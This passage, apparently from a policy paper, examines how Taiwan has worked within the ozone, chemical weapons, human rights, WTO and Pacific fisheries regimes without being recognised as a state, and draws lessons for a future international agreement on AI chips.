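The literal reading gave up the main means of pressing Taiwan to comply. Hogwood admitted that Britain could tell the Taiwanese what it expected but would find this hard to enforce. The speaking note suggested telling them informally that the reading depended on their "good behaviour".

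Britain's Department of Trade and Industry had a more forceful idea. Its letter *Montreal Protocol* (1993) points out that the literal reading created no rights or duties between Taiwan and the ozone treaty's members, so they could impose the same trade bans on their own authority if Taiwan fell short. Taiwan was then seeking to join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Ian Fletcher, who wrote the letter, expected Taiwan to object that such bans broke the GATT's rule that members must normally treat one another's goods equally. But Article XX of the GATT permits measures "necessary to protect" life or health, and Fletcher thought a ban on trade in ozone-destroying chemicals would qualify. Taiwan now relies on Article XX(b) to justify its own import ban on these chemicals, according to the WTO's *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)*,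 which uses Taiwan's short name in that organisation.

A European Community regulation complicated the British plan because it restricted trade with "non-Parties", without the word "State", and the European Commission considered Taiwan a non-party. Britain asked for a change of wording, and a draft of June 1993 used "any State not party" in most of the trade articles. It is unclear how strictly European customs officers applied the bans to Taiwan over the next decade, and the British papers give no figure for the trade at stake.

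The European Commission settled the question itself in 2006. Its *Commission Decision of 6 March 2006* (2006) found that Taiwan was "in full compliance" with the protocol and had sent its data to the treaty's secretariat, and exempted Taiwan from the EU's trade restrictions. Compliance and data reporting are the conditions in paragraph 8, but the Commission applied them without waiting for a meeting of the parties. It also avoided the question of statehood by using Taiwan's full WTO name, "the separate customs territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu".

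### Taiwan's phase-out

Taiwan followed the treaty closely throughout this period. The government set up a working group across several ministries in 1989 and issued its first controls in 1993 (Tsai 2024, *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances*). Consumption of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, fell to zero in 1994. CFCs and two industrial solvents followed in 1996.

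This was the timetable for developed countries. Developing countries that joined the treaty, including the PRC, got ten extra years and could draw on a fund to pay for the change. Neither was open to Taiwan. A worldwide ban on producing CFCs and halons began only in 2010, as Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) note in an official report on a later meeting. Taiwan therefore kept to a stricter schedule than it would have had as a province of China, the status Beijing claimed for it.

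Taiwan next cut hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the milder chemicals that replaced CFCs in many uses. The government took 1996 consumption as its baseline and lowered the annual limit in steps:

| From | Annual limit, in tonnes weighted by damage to the ozone layer | Share of baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 638 | 100% |
| 2004 | 415 | 65% |
| 2010 | 160 | 25% |
| 2015 | 64 | 10% |
| 2020 | 3.2 | 0.5% |

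Taiwan's only HCFC manufacturer stopped production in 2005. Tsai gives 2030 as the date for zero consumption, but ChemRadar's *Taiwan Revises HCFCs Management Regulations, Aims for Zero Consumption by 2026* (2025) reports a draft rule that would bring this forward to January 2026. In February 2025 the government also announced rules on hydrofluorocarbons, another family of refrigerants, in response to an amendment that the treaty's members adopted in 2016, according to Taiwan Today's *MOENV announces new regulations on HFCs* (2025).

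Taiwan could move quickly because its Air Pollution Control Act requires the environment ministry to regulate substances that international environmental conventions control. The ministry can therefore copy a new treaty rule into a regulation without a new law each time. One such regulation, in line with the protocol, restricts which countries Taiwan may import the pesticide methyl bromide from, which is the kind of restriction paragraph 8 requires.

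The trade bans may have played only a modest part in Taiwan's CFC phase-out. Taiwan set up its working group before the first import ban took effect, and long before Taiwan reached zero CFCs, the United States and Japan had decided that the bans did not apply to it. But Taiwan could not be sure that this tolerance would last. Officials in Brussels interpreted the rules less favorably, and Taiwan needed the same governments' support to join the GATT.

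Officials from Taiwan's environment and foreign ministries attended the 2014 meeting in Paris with ITRI, partly to publicise Taiwan's compliance, according to Wu, Wang and Hsiao's *Report on Participation in the 10th Meeting of the Conference* (2015). Ministry officials were still attending in 2024, when the members met in Bangkok.

### What the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, checks what members declare and inspects their plants. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to the risk they pose and how widely industry uses them. Members have to follow different rules for each when they trade with a non-party:

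| Schedule | Chemicals | Trade with a non-party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weapons such as sarin, and ingredients with little or no peaceful use | None |
| 2 | Other weapon ingredients and toxic chemicals, with limited industrial uses | None since April 2000 |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | Exports need a certificate from the importing government |

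The certificate for Schedule 3 chemicals states that the buyer will use them only for permitted purposes and will not pass them on. It also lists the quantities and end users.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent of paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol, so members may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to a non-party even if it has destroyed all its weapons and opened every factory to inspectors. The literal reading that helped Taiwan under the Montreal Protocol does not work here either. The protocol forbids trade with a "State not party", so an entity that is not a state can fall outside the ban, but the convention allows Schedule 2 transfers only to and from "States Parties", and Taiwan cannot be one if it is not a state.

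### How the PRC became the supplier

Much of what is known about the effect on Taiwan comes from a leaked secret American cable, the American Institute in Taiwan's *CWC-Restricted Chemicals in Taiwan* (2007). Taiwan's high-tech firms used small amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals to clean and treat semiconductors and to make LEDs and special glass. Officials in Taipei said most of the stocks dated from before the 2000 cut-off. Customs records showed only one foreign source after that, the PRC, which supplied five types of Schedule 2 chemicals, worth about $5 million in total, between January 2004 and October 2006.

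Beijing did not regard this as a breach because it considered the shipments "internal transfers" within China, to which the convention's export limits do not apply. It made a similar argument in Copenhagen, where its delegate said the province was already bound through China's membership. But Beijing had no authority on the island in either case. It could not inspect or punish the Taiwanese buyers, and it had no direct contact with Taiwan's customs service to confirm that a shipment had arrived.

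The PRC also supplied about half of Taiwan's imports of Schedule 3 chemicals, which other countries were free to sell to Taiwan. Exporters in those countries needed a certificate from the Bureau of Foreign Trade, part of Taiwan's economics ministry, but Beijing accepted unofficial certificates from Taiwanese industry associations, which were much easier to get. AIT suspected that, because PRC officials saw only this paperwork, they might not know that Schedule 2 chemicals were going to Taiwan.

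The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade ban, which is meant to disadvantage governments that stay outside the treaty, hardly affected Taiwan's factories. The American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) saw no acute shortage, because firms had stockpiles, some domestic production and imports from the PRC. It also saw no sign of a chemical weapons programme, though the Taiwanese officials it met claimed to have no information about military stocks. AIT worried more that Beijing could cut off chemicals essential to Taiwan, which then did about two-thirds of the world's contract chipmaking.

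### The search for inspectors

According to AIT, Beijing claimed to be open to practical ways of including Taiwan in the convention but wanted Taipei to accept the one-China principle first. AIT called Beijing's proposals "non-starters" and accused Beijing of blocking efforts to find wording that both sides could accept. It thought Beijing had little reason to change an arrangement that benefited the PRC. This account comes from US officials who were trying to reduce the PRC's role in the trade.

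On 7 March 2007 AIT discussed another approach with officials from Taiwan's economics and foreign ministries. Inspectors from Australia, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States would visit civilian and military sites in Taiwan under rules like those of the convention. The same five countries would replace the PRC as suppliers. The Taiwanese officials liked the idea but said it would need approval at the highest level. They ruled out any inspection that involved PRC officials.

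Like the American fallback in the nuclear agreement, the plan relied on friendly governments to carry out inspections in place of an international agency. It also had a legal problem that the cable does not mention. All five countries belong to the convention, which forbids them to sell Schedule 2 chemicals to Taiwan no matter how thoroughly they inspect it.

It is unclear how far the idea got. The cable describes a "total lack of outside inspection or monitoring" in 2007 and mentions no declarations by Taiwan to the OPCW or requests for OPCW inspectors. *Global Non-Proliferation and the Taiwan Dilemma* (Kassenova, 2012) and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2013) still describe Taiwan as outside the convention, and neither mentions foreign inspections of its chemical plants.

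Taiwan had meanwhile put internationally controlled goods, including chemicals, on its own export-control list. Kassenova attributes Taiwan's restraint on weapons-related trade to American pressure and to its wish to look like a reliable trading partner and belong to the international community. She adds that other governments have limited means of holding Taiwan to rules it has no legal duty to obey.

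### Which design worked better for Taiwan

The ozone treaty produced much better results than the chemical weapons treaty, though the comparison is not entirely fair. A government can use customs statistics to show that it has stopped using CFCs, but proving that it has no secret chemical weapons requires inspectors and access to military sites. The evidence on the chemical weapons treaty also depends heavily on one cable from 2007.

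The written exception was useful even though the members never granted it to Taiwan. Taipei could learn from it what to do and what data to send, and the European Commission could apply its standard independently. The weak point was the members' vote, because they would not risk China's participation for Taiwan's sake. The Schedule 3 certificate avoids that vote. An exporting government only has to accept a document from Taiwan's Bureau of Foreign Trade, and many governments that do not recognise Taiwan have been willing to do so. But Beijing did not insist on the official version of the certificate, and the certificate works only if every member does.

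An AI agreement that banned trade in chips with non-parties would hurt its own members first, since they buy most of their AI chips from Taiwan. They would need an exemption for Taiwan from the start. The ozone case suggests letting each member grant it against published criteria, without a collective vote. The drafters would also have to define "non-party" without relying on the word "State". Otherwise some members could decide that the trade rules do not cover Taiwan, as the United States and Japan did over CFCs.

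## Human rights treaties that Taiwan ratified and the UN would not accept

Taiwan carried out the ozone phase-out mainly through ministry regulations, but it went further with several UN human rights treaties. Its legislature approved the treaties and passed laws making them binding inside Taiwan, although the UN refused the ratification documents.

Those laws have had some effect. In August 2026 Taiwan's election commission cited one of the treaties when it blocked a referendum on caning criminals. But Taiwan has left laws that conflict with the treaties in place for years after its own deadlines for fixing them, and no foreign government has a treaty right to object.

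### The women's rights convention

The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women (CEDAW) dates from 1979, eight years after Taiwan lost its UN seat. Taiwan had therefore never signed it and had to accede. The Legislative Yuan approved the accession in January 2007, and the president then signed the document.

Taiwan had no UN mission to deliver its ratification document, so Nauru, then an ally, submitted it in March 2007. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon returned it to Nauru's representative on 28 March, according to *Taiwan's status remains 'unsettled'* (2007), a Heritage Foundation commentary by the former American diplomat John Tkacik. Ban cited Resolution 2758, which he interpreted as making Taiwan part of the PRC.

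Ban could have followed the General Assembly's practice and returned the document without giving a view on who owned Taiwan. Chen argues that Ban exceeded his powers, because the Secretary-General is an administrator and cannot settle territorial claims.

American officials first disagreed about whether to object. Tkacik writes that many in the State Department thought Taiwan had brought the trouble on itself. Others won the argument by warning that treaties signed by Beijing might bind Taiwan if Ban's wording stood. The Department of Agriculture worried that Beijing, which banned American beef, might use the world animal health body to make Taiwan ban it too. In late July American diplomats told a senior UN lawyer that Ban's position was "not universally held" by UN members, and left him an unsigned paper with nine points.

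Ban dropped the wording but still did not accept the document. The PRC had ratified CEDAW in 1980. Under his original reading, the convention therefore already covered women in Taiwan, and Beijing was responsible for how Taiwan treated them even though it cannot change the law there.

### The two covenants

Taipei had a better legal case for joining the UN's two main human rights treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) covers matters such as fair trials, free speech and torture. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR) covers work, health, education and housing. Taiwan's ambassador signed both on 5 October 1967, while Taipei still held China's seat, and the Legislative Yuan approved them on 31 March 2009, according to the Taipei Times (2009). President Ma Ying-jeou signed the instruments of ratification two months later,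 according to Taiwan Today. On 15 June the UN's chief lawyer, Patricia O'Brien, wrote that the Secretary-General could not accept them, again because of Resolution 2758.

The ICCPR lets any UN member sign and any signatory ratify. It does not require a signatory to still be a UN member when it ratifies. When Beijing signed the ICCPR in 1998, it declared Taipei's 1967 signature "illegal and null and void", which weakened the idea that the signature now belonged to the PRC. Taipei can therefore argue that it remains the signatory and may ratify. The likely reply is that Taipei signed in China's name, so only the government that the UN recognises as China's can ratify. Taipei has no obvious court in which to test its argument.

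The UN refused Taiwan's ratification of the ICCPR, which the PRC has never ratified. In the UN's view, Taiwan is part of a country that the covenant does not fully bind, even though the government that runs Taiwan had asked to be bound by it.

### How the implementation act works

The Legislative Yuan passed the covenants along with an act to implement them. This gave the covenants legal effect in Taiwan whether or not the UN accepted the documents (commentary in the Taipei Times, 2009).

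The Judicial Yuan's text of the implementation act (2009) has nine articles. Article 2 gives the covenants' human rights provisions the force of domestic law. Article 4 obliges every level of government to respect those rights and to protect people from abuse by others. Other articles require a human rights reporting system and require agencies to prioritize the necessary spending, as far as public finances allow. Article 8 gave agencies two years to amend or repeal every law, regulation and practice that conflicted with the covenants.

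Under article 3, anyone applying the covenants must consult the interpretations of the Human Rights Committee, the UN expert body that monitors the ICCPR. Taiwan cannot vote for the committee's members or argue its case before them, but officials and judges in Taiwan are supposed to take into account any new interpretation the committee publishes.

According to the Ministry of Justice's copy of the act (2009), the cabinet brought it into force on 10 December 2009, and the deadline for changing conflicting laws was December 2011. The government missed that deadline. In a report republished by the Taiwan Association for Human Rights, Kao Ying-cheng, a lawyer with the Taiwanese campaign group the Judicial Reform Foundation, said up to 29% of the conflicting laws were still awaiting amendment.

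Kao also complained that courts were still applying laws that the act had made outdated. His example was the Assembly and Parade Act, which restricts demonstrations. Prosecutors had charged Lin Chia-fan, an academic, with leading a protest in November 2008 against police interference with the right to protest.

The implementation act does not specify what a judge should do when a covenant contradicts another statute. Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission, in *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR)*, describes the act as taking precedence over other domestic laws, but none of its nine articles contains such a rule. A judge has grounds for setting an old law aside but no clear instruction to do so. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2017) warned that protection would stay "superficial" unless officials and courts used the covenants in everyday decisions.

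The law on demonstrations is still under dispute. Foreign experts who reviewed Taiwan's record in May 2026 recommended that protest organisers should only have to notify the authorities, not get their permission, according to the CIVICUS Monitor's *Taiwan* (2026). They also criticised a law against spreading rumours as too vague. The cabinet had already told the interior ministry to reconsider that law, but had set no timetable.

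Taiwan passed a separate act for CEDAW in May 2011. It took effect on 1 January 2012 and allowed three years for amending conflicting laws, the Taipei Times (2011) reported. Taiwan missed that deadline too. In July 2026 a member of the National Human Rights Commission complained that some laws still did not comply, including the Genetic Health Act, which governs abortion, according to the Central News Agency's *CEDAW International Review* (2026).

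### Foreign experts in Taipei

Countries that belong to these treaties send regular reports to UN committees, which question their officials and publish recommendations. Taiwan cannot take part, so it runs its own version of the process. The government writes a report, and the National Human Rights Commission and campaign groups write their own assessments. Foreign experts send the government a list of questions, which it answers in writing. They then travel to Taipei to question officials and hear from campaigners, and publish their findings at the end of the visit.

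Taiwan first tried this kind of review with CEDAW in 2009, when it invited former members of the UN's CEDAW committee. Its fifth CEDAW review opened on 13 July 2026. It held reviews under the two covenants in February 2013, January 2017 and May 2022, and from 11 to 15 May 2026. Taiwan has since used the same model for other treaties, including the convention against racial discrimination, which a panel of four experts reviewed in April 2024.

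The review panels have been fairly blunt, even though the government chooses the reviewers and its justice ministry organises the covenant reviews. Manfred Nowak, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, chaired the ICCPR panel in 2017, and that year's report listed 78 observations and recommendations, according to the Taipei Times (2017). In 2022 the experts were "extremely disappointed" that the government had done so little about the death penalty, the Taipei Times (2022) reported.

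Campaigners value the reviews. The Judicial Reform Foundation told the 2026 panel that the experts' findings had been "an important driving force" for changes in law and policy since 2013. The 2017 panel wanted Taiwan to decriminalise adultery, and the Constitutional Court struck down the offence in 2020. Taiwanese campaigners had long wanted the same thing, so it is hard to say how much the panel contributed.

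Taiwan also set up the National Human Rights Commission in 2020, which Nowak welcomed. But the commission sits inside the Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates officials, and its survival depends on appointments there. The CEDAW reviewers of July 2026 urged Taiwan to make it independent by law, attached to no other body, as South Korea has done, according to CNA's *CEDAW Reviewers Urge Law to Make Rights Commission Independent* (2026). Covenants Watch, a coalition of Taiwanese campaign groups, had complained in December 2025 that the commission mostly handled individual cases and had no system for monitoring rights, Focus Taiwan reported.

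What follows each covenant review depends on the government's willingness to act. In its *Completion of the International Review of the Fourth National Report*, the Ministry of Justice promises to track the 2026 recommendations and press each agency for a plan. The UN's committees cannot force a state to follow their recommendations either, but a state that ignores them has to explain itself to a body it did not appoint.

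### The death penalty

Article 6 of the ICCPR allows the death penalty only for "the most serious crimes", as a Taiwanese campaigner, Lin Hsin-yi, pointed out in the week the legislature approved the covenant. The review panels went further, asking Taiwan to work towards abolition and to stop executions in the meantime. Successive governments have refused, although executions have become rarer. The most recent was in January 2025.

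In 2026 the experts again called for a moratorium and criticised the government for using opinion polls to justify executions, according to JURIST's *Taiwan dispatch* (2026). Most people in Taiwan support the death penalty. The National Human Rights Commission sides with the experts and in June 2026 called for an end to executions as a first step towards abolition.

In 2024 Taiwan's Constitutional Court upheld the death penalty but confined it to the gravest cases of "the most serious offences", a phrase close to the wording of article 6. It also required judges to be unanimous, made a defence lawyer and oral argument compulsory in the final appeal, and ruled out death sentences for defendants whose mental disability makes them unfit for trial. All 37 prisoners who had brought the case could then seek a review. By May 2026 the Prosecutor General had filed special appeals in five cases, one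 of them for a man who had already died in prison.

These changes bring Taiwan closer to the covenant's requirements, but they fall short of what the reviewers want. They came from a ruling on Taiwan's constitution, so the covenant was only part of the cause.

### The caning referendum

In August 2026 the opposition parties used their majority in the Legislative Yuan to call a referendum on caning people convicted of crimes such as sexual assault and fraud. The DPP opposed it. The Human Rights Committee said in 1992 that article 7 of the ICCPR, which bans torture and cruel punishment, also prohibits corporal punishment. The experts who visited in May 2026 confirmed this, according to Amnesty International's *Taiwan* (2026).

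The Central Election Commission rejected the referendum on 28 August. Its chairman, Michael You, said Taiwan had already put its international human rights commitments into law, Reuters reported. This is roughly how the implementation act should work. A UN committee on which Taiwan has no say interpreted the covenant, and a Taiwanese authority relied on it to stop a referendum the legislature wanted.

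However, the commission might well have rejected the proposal without the covenant. All seven commissioners who voted found that it failed two provisions of the Referendum Act, according to Chin's *Caning and Traffic-Fine Referendums Both Out* (2026). According to JURIST's *Taiwan Central Election Commission blocks referendum introducing judicial caning* (2026), the commission held that voters could not use a referendum to create a new system of criminal penalties, and it added the point about article 7.

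The KMT accused the commission of taking away the people's right to a referendum and demanded its full reasons. The ruling leaves the legislature free to pass an ordinary law on caning, and opposition members have already proposed bills. The implementation act is an ordinary law too, so the KMT and TPP together have the votes to amend it. The Constitutional Court could still rule caning unconstitutional.

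### What Taiwan gained and lost

People in Taiwan gained rights they can cite in court, and campaigners gained a regular occasion to embarrass the government. Beijing could not prevent either. An AI agreement could apply to TSMC's factories in the same way. If Taiwan copied the agreement's rules into its own law, that law would bind the company even if the depositary sent back Taipei's ratification.

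Other governments would get much less from such a law. By March 2026 the ICCPR had 175 parties, and 116 states had joined the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, according to UN Geneva (2026). Nobody can bring such a complaint against Taiwan. If Taipei repealed the implementation act, it would breach no treaty obligation that the UN recognises, and foreign governments could protest but would have no legal claim.

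Taiwan gained no claims on the treaties' other parties either. This matters little for human rights, since a government can stop torturing prisoners whatever its neighbours do. Limits on AI chips are different, because each government accepts them largely in return for limits on its rivals. Taiwan would restrict its most valuable industry with no legal right to make anyone else comply. Its partners would rely on a law that 57 legislators could repeal, and would probably want a separate agreement with Taipei, such as the one on which the nuclear inspections are based.

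## Joining under another name at the World Trade Organization and in Pacific fisheries

Taiwan could join the human rights treaties only as a state, and the UN would not treat it as one. Two other agreements are open to participants that are not states. The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits a "separate customs territory" as well as states, and Taiwan has been a full member on that basis since 1 January 2002. A convention on tuna and similar fish in the western and central Pacific lets a "fishing entity" take part, and Taiwan votes in its commission alongside the PRC.

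Beijing accepted both arrangements, but it opposes Taiwan's entry into the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a 12-economy trade pact that also admits customs territories. Taiwan applied in 2021, and the members have still not opened talks.

### A customs territory instead of a state

A customs territory is an area with its own tariffs and trade rules. Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement, reprinted by the WTO (2021), opens membership to any state or "separate customs territory possessing full autonomy" over its external trade and the other matters the agreement covers. An applicant has to show that it runs its own trade policy, which Taiwan does, so Taiwan can qualify without anyone deciding whether it is a state.

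The WTO's forerunner, the GATT, had a similar clause, and Taipei applied under it. Its earlier link with the GATT had rested on its claim to represent China. According to the legal article *An Entity Sui Generis in the WTO*, Taipei became an observer in 1965 and lost that status in 1971 after losing its UN seat. When it applied on 1 January 1990, it did so on behalf of the customs territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, the islands it actually governs. Its letter described the government as fully autonomous in the territory's external trade, the Geneva trade bulletin SUNS (1990) reported.

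Britain, which was responsible for Hong Kong's foreign relations, sponsored its entry into the GATT in 1986. Taiwan applied in its own right, so it did not need Beijing as a sponsor.

Some in Taipei hoped that joining the GATT would bring recognition as well as trade. Arthur K. Yeh, vice-president of a policy institute there, argued in 1989 that negotiating entry with other governments "would be tantamount to recognising each other's sovereignty", but the GATT's members took care to rule that out.

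### Beijing first, Taipei second

The GATT Council, which ran the organisation between full sessions, did not take up the application until 29 September 1992. Its chairman, the Indian ambassador B. K. Zutshi, then announced terms he had negotiated in private. SUNS's *GATT Council Establishes Working Party on Accession of "Chinese Taipeh"* (1992) gives the terms.

Zutshi said everyone acknowledged there was only one China. Many members agreed with Beijing that Taiwan should not enter before the PRC, though some did not. The Council would set up a working party to negotiate Taiwan's terms, but it would adopt the PRC's terms of entry before examining Taiwan's. Taiwan's delegates would have the same standing as those of Hong Kong and Macao, then under British and Portuguese rule, and their standing would have no bearing on sovereignty.

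Beijing also got its own application moving again. A working party had been considering it since 1988, but the work almost stopped after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. SUNS (1992) described the restart as what Beijing got in return for letting Taiwan's application go ahead. As part of the settlement, the Council's agenda called Taiwan "Chinese Taipei", the name its athletes use at the Olympics. In SUNS's view, this made China's claim to sovereignty clear.

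Taipei had to accept a chairman's statement that fitted Beijing's position better than its own, but the treaty Taiwan later signed does not repeat his words about one China. Taiwan's delegation was also able to attend the next Council meeting as an observer, according to the GATT's *Minutes of Meeting* (1992).

Governments kept to the agreed order. In October 1994 Ireland's foreign minister told parliament that his government supported handling the two applications in parallel, with the PRC's terms adopted first (Oireachtas, 1994). Taiwan's government negotiated with 30 countries between 1994 and 2000, and its working party held more than 200 meetings. Regardless of progress in those talks, Taiwan could not join until the PRC had finished its own.

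The Legislative Yuan passed 14 laws related to Taiwan's WTO accession on 31 October 2001, according to Taiwan's Presidential Office. Ministers meeting in Doha approved the PRC's entry on 10 November and Taiwan's on 11 November, and Taiwan signed the next day, the WTO reported. The Legislative Yuan then approved the accession, and President Chen Shui-bian signed the papers on 22 November, according to TIPLO's *President Chen approves Taiwan's entry to WTO* (2001).

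Taiwan still had to deposit its ratification with the WTO's Director-General. The UN later turned Taiwan away at the same step when it tried to join human rights treaties. The notice in the WTO's *Protocol of Accession of the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan* (2001) records that "the Government of the Separate Customs Territory" deposited its instrument of ratification on 2 December. The Director-General did not need to form a view on Taiwan's status, because the treaty was open to customs territories and the members had already approved Taiwan's accession.

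### What Taiwan can do as a WTO member

Under the WTO protocol, Taiwan "becomes a Member", with no lesser class of membership for customs territories. Trade rules require a member outside the International Monetary Fund to sign a special agreement on currency exchange. Taiwan is excluded from the fund, so the protocol includes such an agreement between Taiwan and the WTO.

The WTO's rules on settling disputes bind every member, so Taiwan can bring a case against any other member, including the PRC, and any of them can bring one against Taiwan. Taiwan cannot bring such claims under the human rights covenants. The right to sue has been weaker since December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body lost the judges it needed to hear new cases. Since then, a government that loses a case has been able to block the ruling by appealing.

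Taiwan remained a WTO member after its invitations to health and aviation meetings stopped in 2016, but disputes over its name have continued. Cameroon, which hosted the WTO's ministerial conference in March 2026, issued Taiwan's delegates visas that described them as coming from "Taiwan, Province of China". In its *Statement on our Involuntary Absence of the MC14* (2026), Taiwan's WTO delegation called the wording unlawful and incompatible with full membership, and said it would not attend. Three days later, the Taiwanese government's *Statement on Visa Exemption* (2026) confirmed the decision, citing insufficient guarantees of smooth entry and equal treatment. Taiwan missed the conference because of the host's wording, but its membership was not affected.

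### A fishing entity in the Pacific

Tuna swim through the waters of many countries and across the high seas, which no country controls. If governments limit their own catches while a large fleet such as Taiwan's stays outside the rules, that fleet can take the fish the others leave.

UN negotiators had already faced this problem in the 1990s, while drafting an agreement on fish stocks that cross boundaries. One draft extended the rules to "other fishing entities whose vessels fish on the high seas". Like the customs territory clause, the phrase describes what the participant does, so any entity with a fleet fishing on the high seas can meet it.

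The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) gave fishing entities a seat and a vote. Governments adopted its founding treaty, the *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Highly Migratory Fish Stocks*, in Honolulu in September 2000. The convention lists the governments that may sign, including the PRC's but not Taiwan's. Article 9 and Annex I let a fishing entity take part on separate terms but do not name Taiwan.

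Taiwan is named in a one-page side document, the WCPFC's *Arrangement for the Participation of Fishing Entities* (2000). In it, the conference invites "Chinese Taipei, as a fishing entity" to participate, and Chinese Taipei declares its intent "to agree to be bound" once it has met its domestic legal requirements. Only Chinese Taipei and the conference's chairman had places to sign, so no other government had to sign alongside Taiwan.

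The declaration of intent did not yet bind Taiwan. Under Annex I, a fishing entity becomes bound 30 days after it delivers a written instrument to the depositary. The depositary is the government of New Zealand, so Taiwan did not have to send its papers through the UN office that has turned it away. A fishing entity can leave on a year's notice, as a state can.

Once bound, Taiwan has nearly the same duties as a state. The commission can limit how much its members catch, where they fish and what gear they use. Members must ensure that their boats accept independent observers authorised by the commission's secretariat, except boats that stay in the member's own waters. Taiwan has therefore agreed to let an international body place people on its private vessels to check the catch.

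Taiwan's rights are also close to a state's. Annex I lets it take part in the commission's work, "including decision-making". The WCPFC's *Rules of Procedure* (2019) give each member one vote, and under a footnote, references to members include Taiwan as the fishing entity.

But the convention reserves some powers for its contracting parties, the states and other participants that have formally joined it. Only they can supply the commission's chair and vice-chair, appoint its executive director and choose where its headquarters are. Amendments take effect after a majority of contracting parties ratify them, so Taiwan's consent does not count.

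States in the commission settle disputes through the procedures in the UN fish stocks agreement. But if a dispute involves a fishing entity and the two sides cannot settle it, either can demand "final and binding arbitration" under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Taiwan and a state can therefore take each other to arbitration without having to settle whether Taiwan is a state. The provisions on participation in Annex I are "solely for the purposes of this Convention", so no one can cite them as recognition.

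### How far the fishing model has spread

The North Pacific Fisheries Commission uses the same category. An official named Ko told the Taipei Times in 2013 that Taiwan would be able to vote there but not chair it. Taiwan had taken part in the negotiations since 2009, alongside the PRC, the United States, Japan and others.

The Atlantic tuna commission, ICCAT, amended its convention to give most of a member's rights to any fishing entity that had obtained "Cooperating Status" by 10 July 2013. An accompanying resolution confirms that only Chinese Taipei had done so. Because of the cut-off date, other governments need not worry that another breakaway territory will use the same clause.

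Taiwan has had much less success in the Indian Ocean. The tuna commission there operates under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which follows the UN's position on Taiwan. In 2005 the commission resolved to "request Taiwan Province of China" to limit its annual catch of bigeye tuna to 35,000 tons. Taiwan's government had no vote on that limit.

### Why Beijing accepted these forms

In its account of the 2000 talks on the Pacific tuna convention, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that Taiwan did a lot of fishing in the region and that its participation would help conserve the stocks. China's delegation therefore agreed that Taiwan could take part as the "Chinese Taipei fishing entity", but insisted that Taiwan could not become a contracting party or a member of the commission.

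In a partial concession to Beijing, the negotiators dropped an earlier draft's definition of "member of the Commission", which had included a fishing entity. Annex I restored much of that definition by providing that references to members include the fishing entity. Beijing can therefore say that Taiwan is not a member, even though Taiwan votes as if it were one.

Even then Beijing abstained in the vote on the convention, because the text still contained provisions it would not accept, and it reserved the right to take further action. France and Tonga also abstained, Japan and South Korea voted against, and the convention passed with 19 votes in favour. The conference could go ahead without Beijing's vote, so Beijing had to choose between tolerating Taiwan's place in the commission and staying out of it. Both China and Taiwan eventually took part, and a list of participants in a WCPFC working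 group after the December 2025 session still includes China and Chinese Taipei.

The deciding factor in Beijing's consent seems to have been that other governments wanted Taiwan in and had some means of getting their way. The names and disclaimers also made the arrangements tolerable to Beijing, as did the fact that trade and fishing are technical matters, on which a territory can have its own administration without being a country, as Hong Kong did. Technical subject matter was not enough by itself, because Beijing has kept Taiwan out of bodies on equally technical subjects, including public health.

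At the GATT, Beijing could not restart its own application without the other members, and they tied it to Taiwan's. They also stood to gain from Taiwan's entry. New Zealand's exporters would save $45 million a year through lower tariffs, according to the New Zealand government's *Taiwan Joins the World Trade Organisation* (2001). In the Pacific, governments had to protect tuna fisheries that a US Senate document calls the largest and most valuable in the world. Fishing limits that left out Taiwan's fleet would have protected those fisheries poorly.

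### The stalled application to the CPTPP

That pressure is weaker in the CPTPP. Its accession clause admits "any State or separate customs territory", and Taiwan applied in September 2021 under its WTO name. The PRC, which had applied less than a week earlier, said it firmly opposed Taiwan's entry. Members decide on new entrants by consensus, so a single government can hold up Taiwan's application.

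More than five years later, the CPTPP's members had not set up a working group to start talks with Taiwan. On 27 November 2026 they agreed to open negotiations with the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and the Philippines and to conclude those with Uruguay soon, according to Tuoi Tre News' *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines* (2026). Neither Taiwan nor the PRC was included. Two days earlier, Japan's Mainichi newspaper had reported that Taiwan could meet the pact's standards but faced political resistance because of China, according to SETN's *Japanese Media Point to "China Factor" Blocking Taiwan's CPTPP Entry*.

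In Newtalk's *Taiwan's CPTPP Bid* (2026), Michael Reilly, Britain's representative in Taipei from 2005 to 2009, says the members have made a fairly cold calculation. He thinks they have more urgent business, and that their trade with Taiwan is too small to justify risking economic punishment from Beijing. His view fits the contrast with the tuna case, since CPTPP members already trade with Taiwan under WTO rules and so lose little by leaving it out.

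Reilly also places some of the responsibility on Taipei. Members may doubt that Taiwan's interest would survive a change of government or a public backlash. Costa Rica is a recent example of that risk. It applied in 2022 and finished negotiating in 2026, then withdrew in late October, just before it was due to sign, partly because its farmers objected. Reilly thinks a strong consensus among Taiwan's parties and industries would make its lobbying abroad more persuasive.

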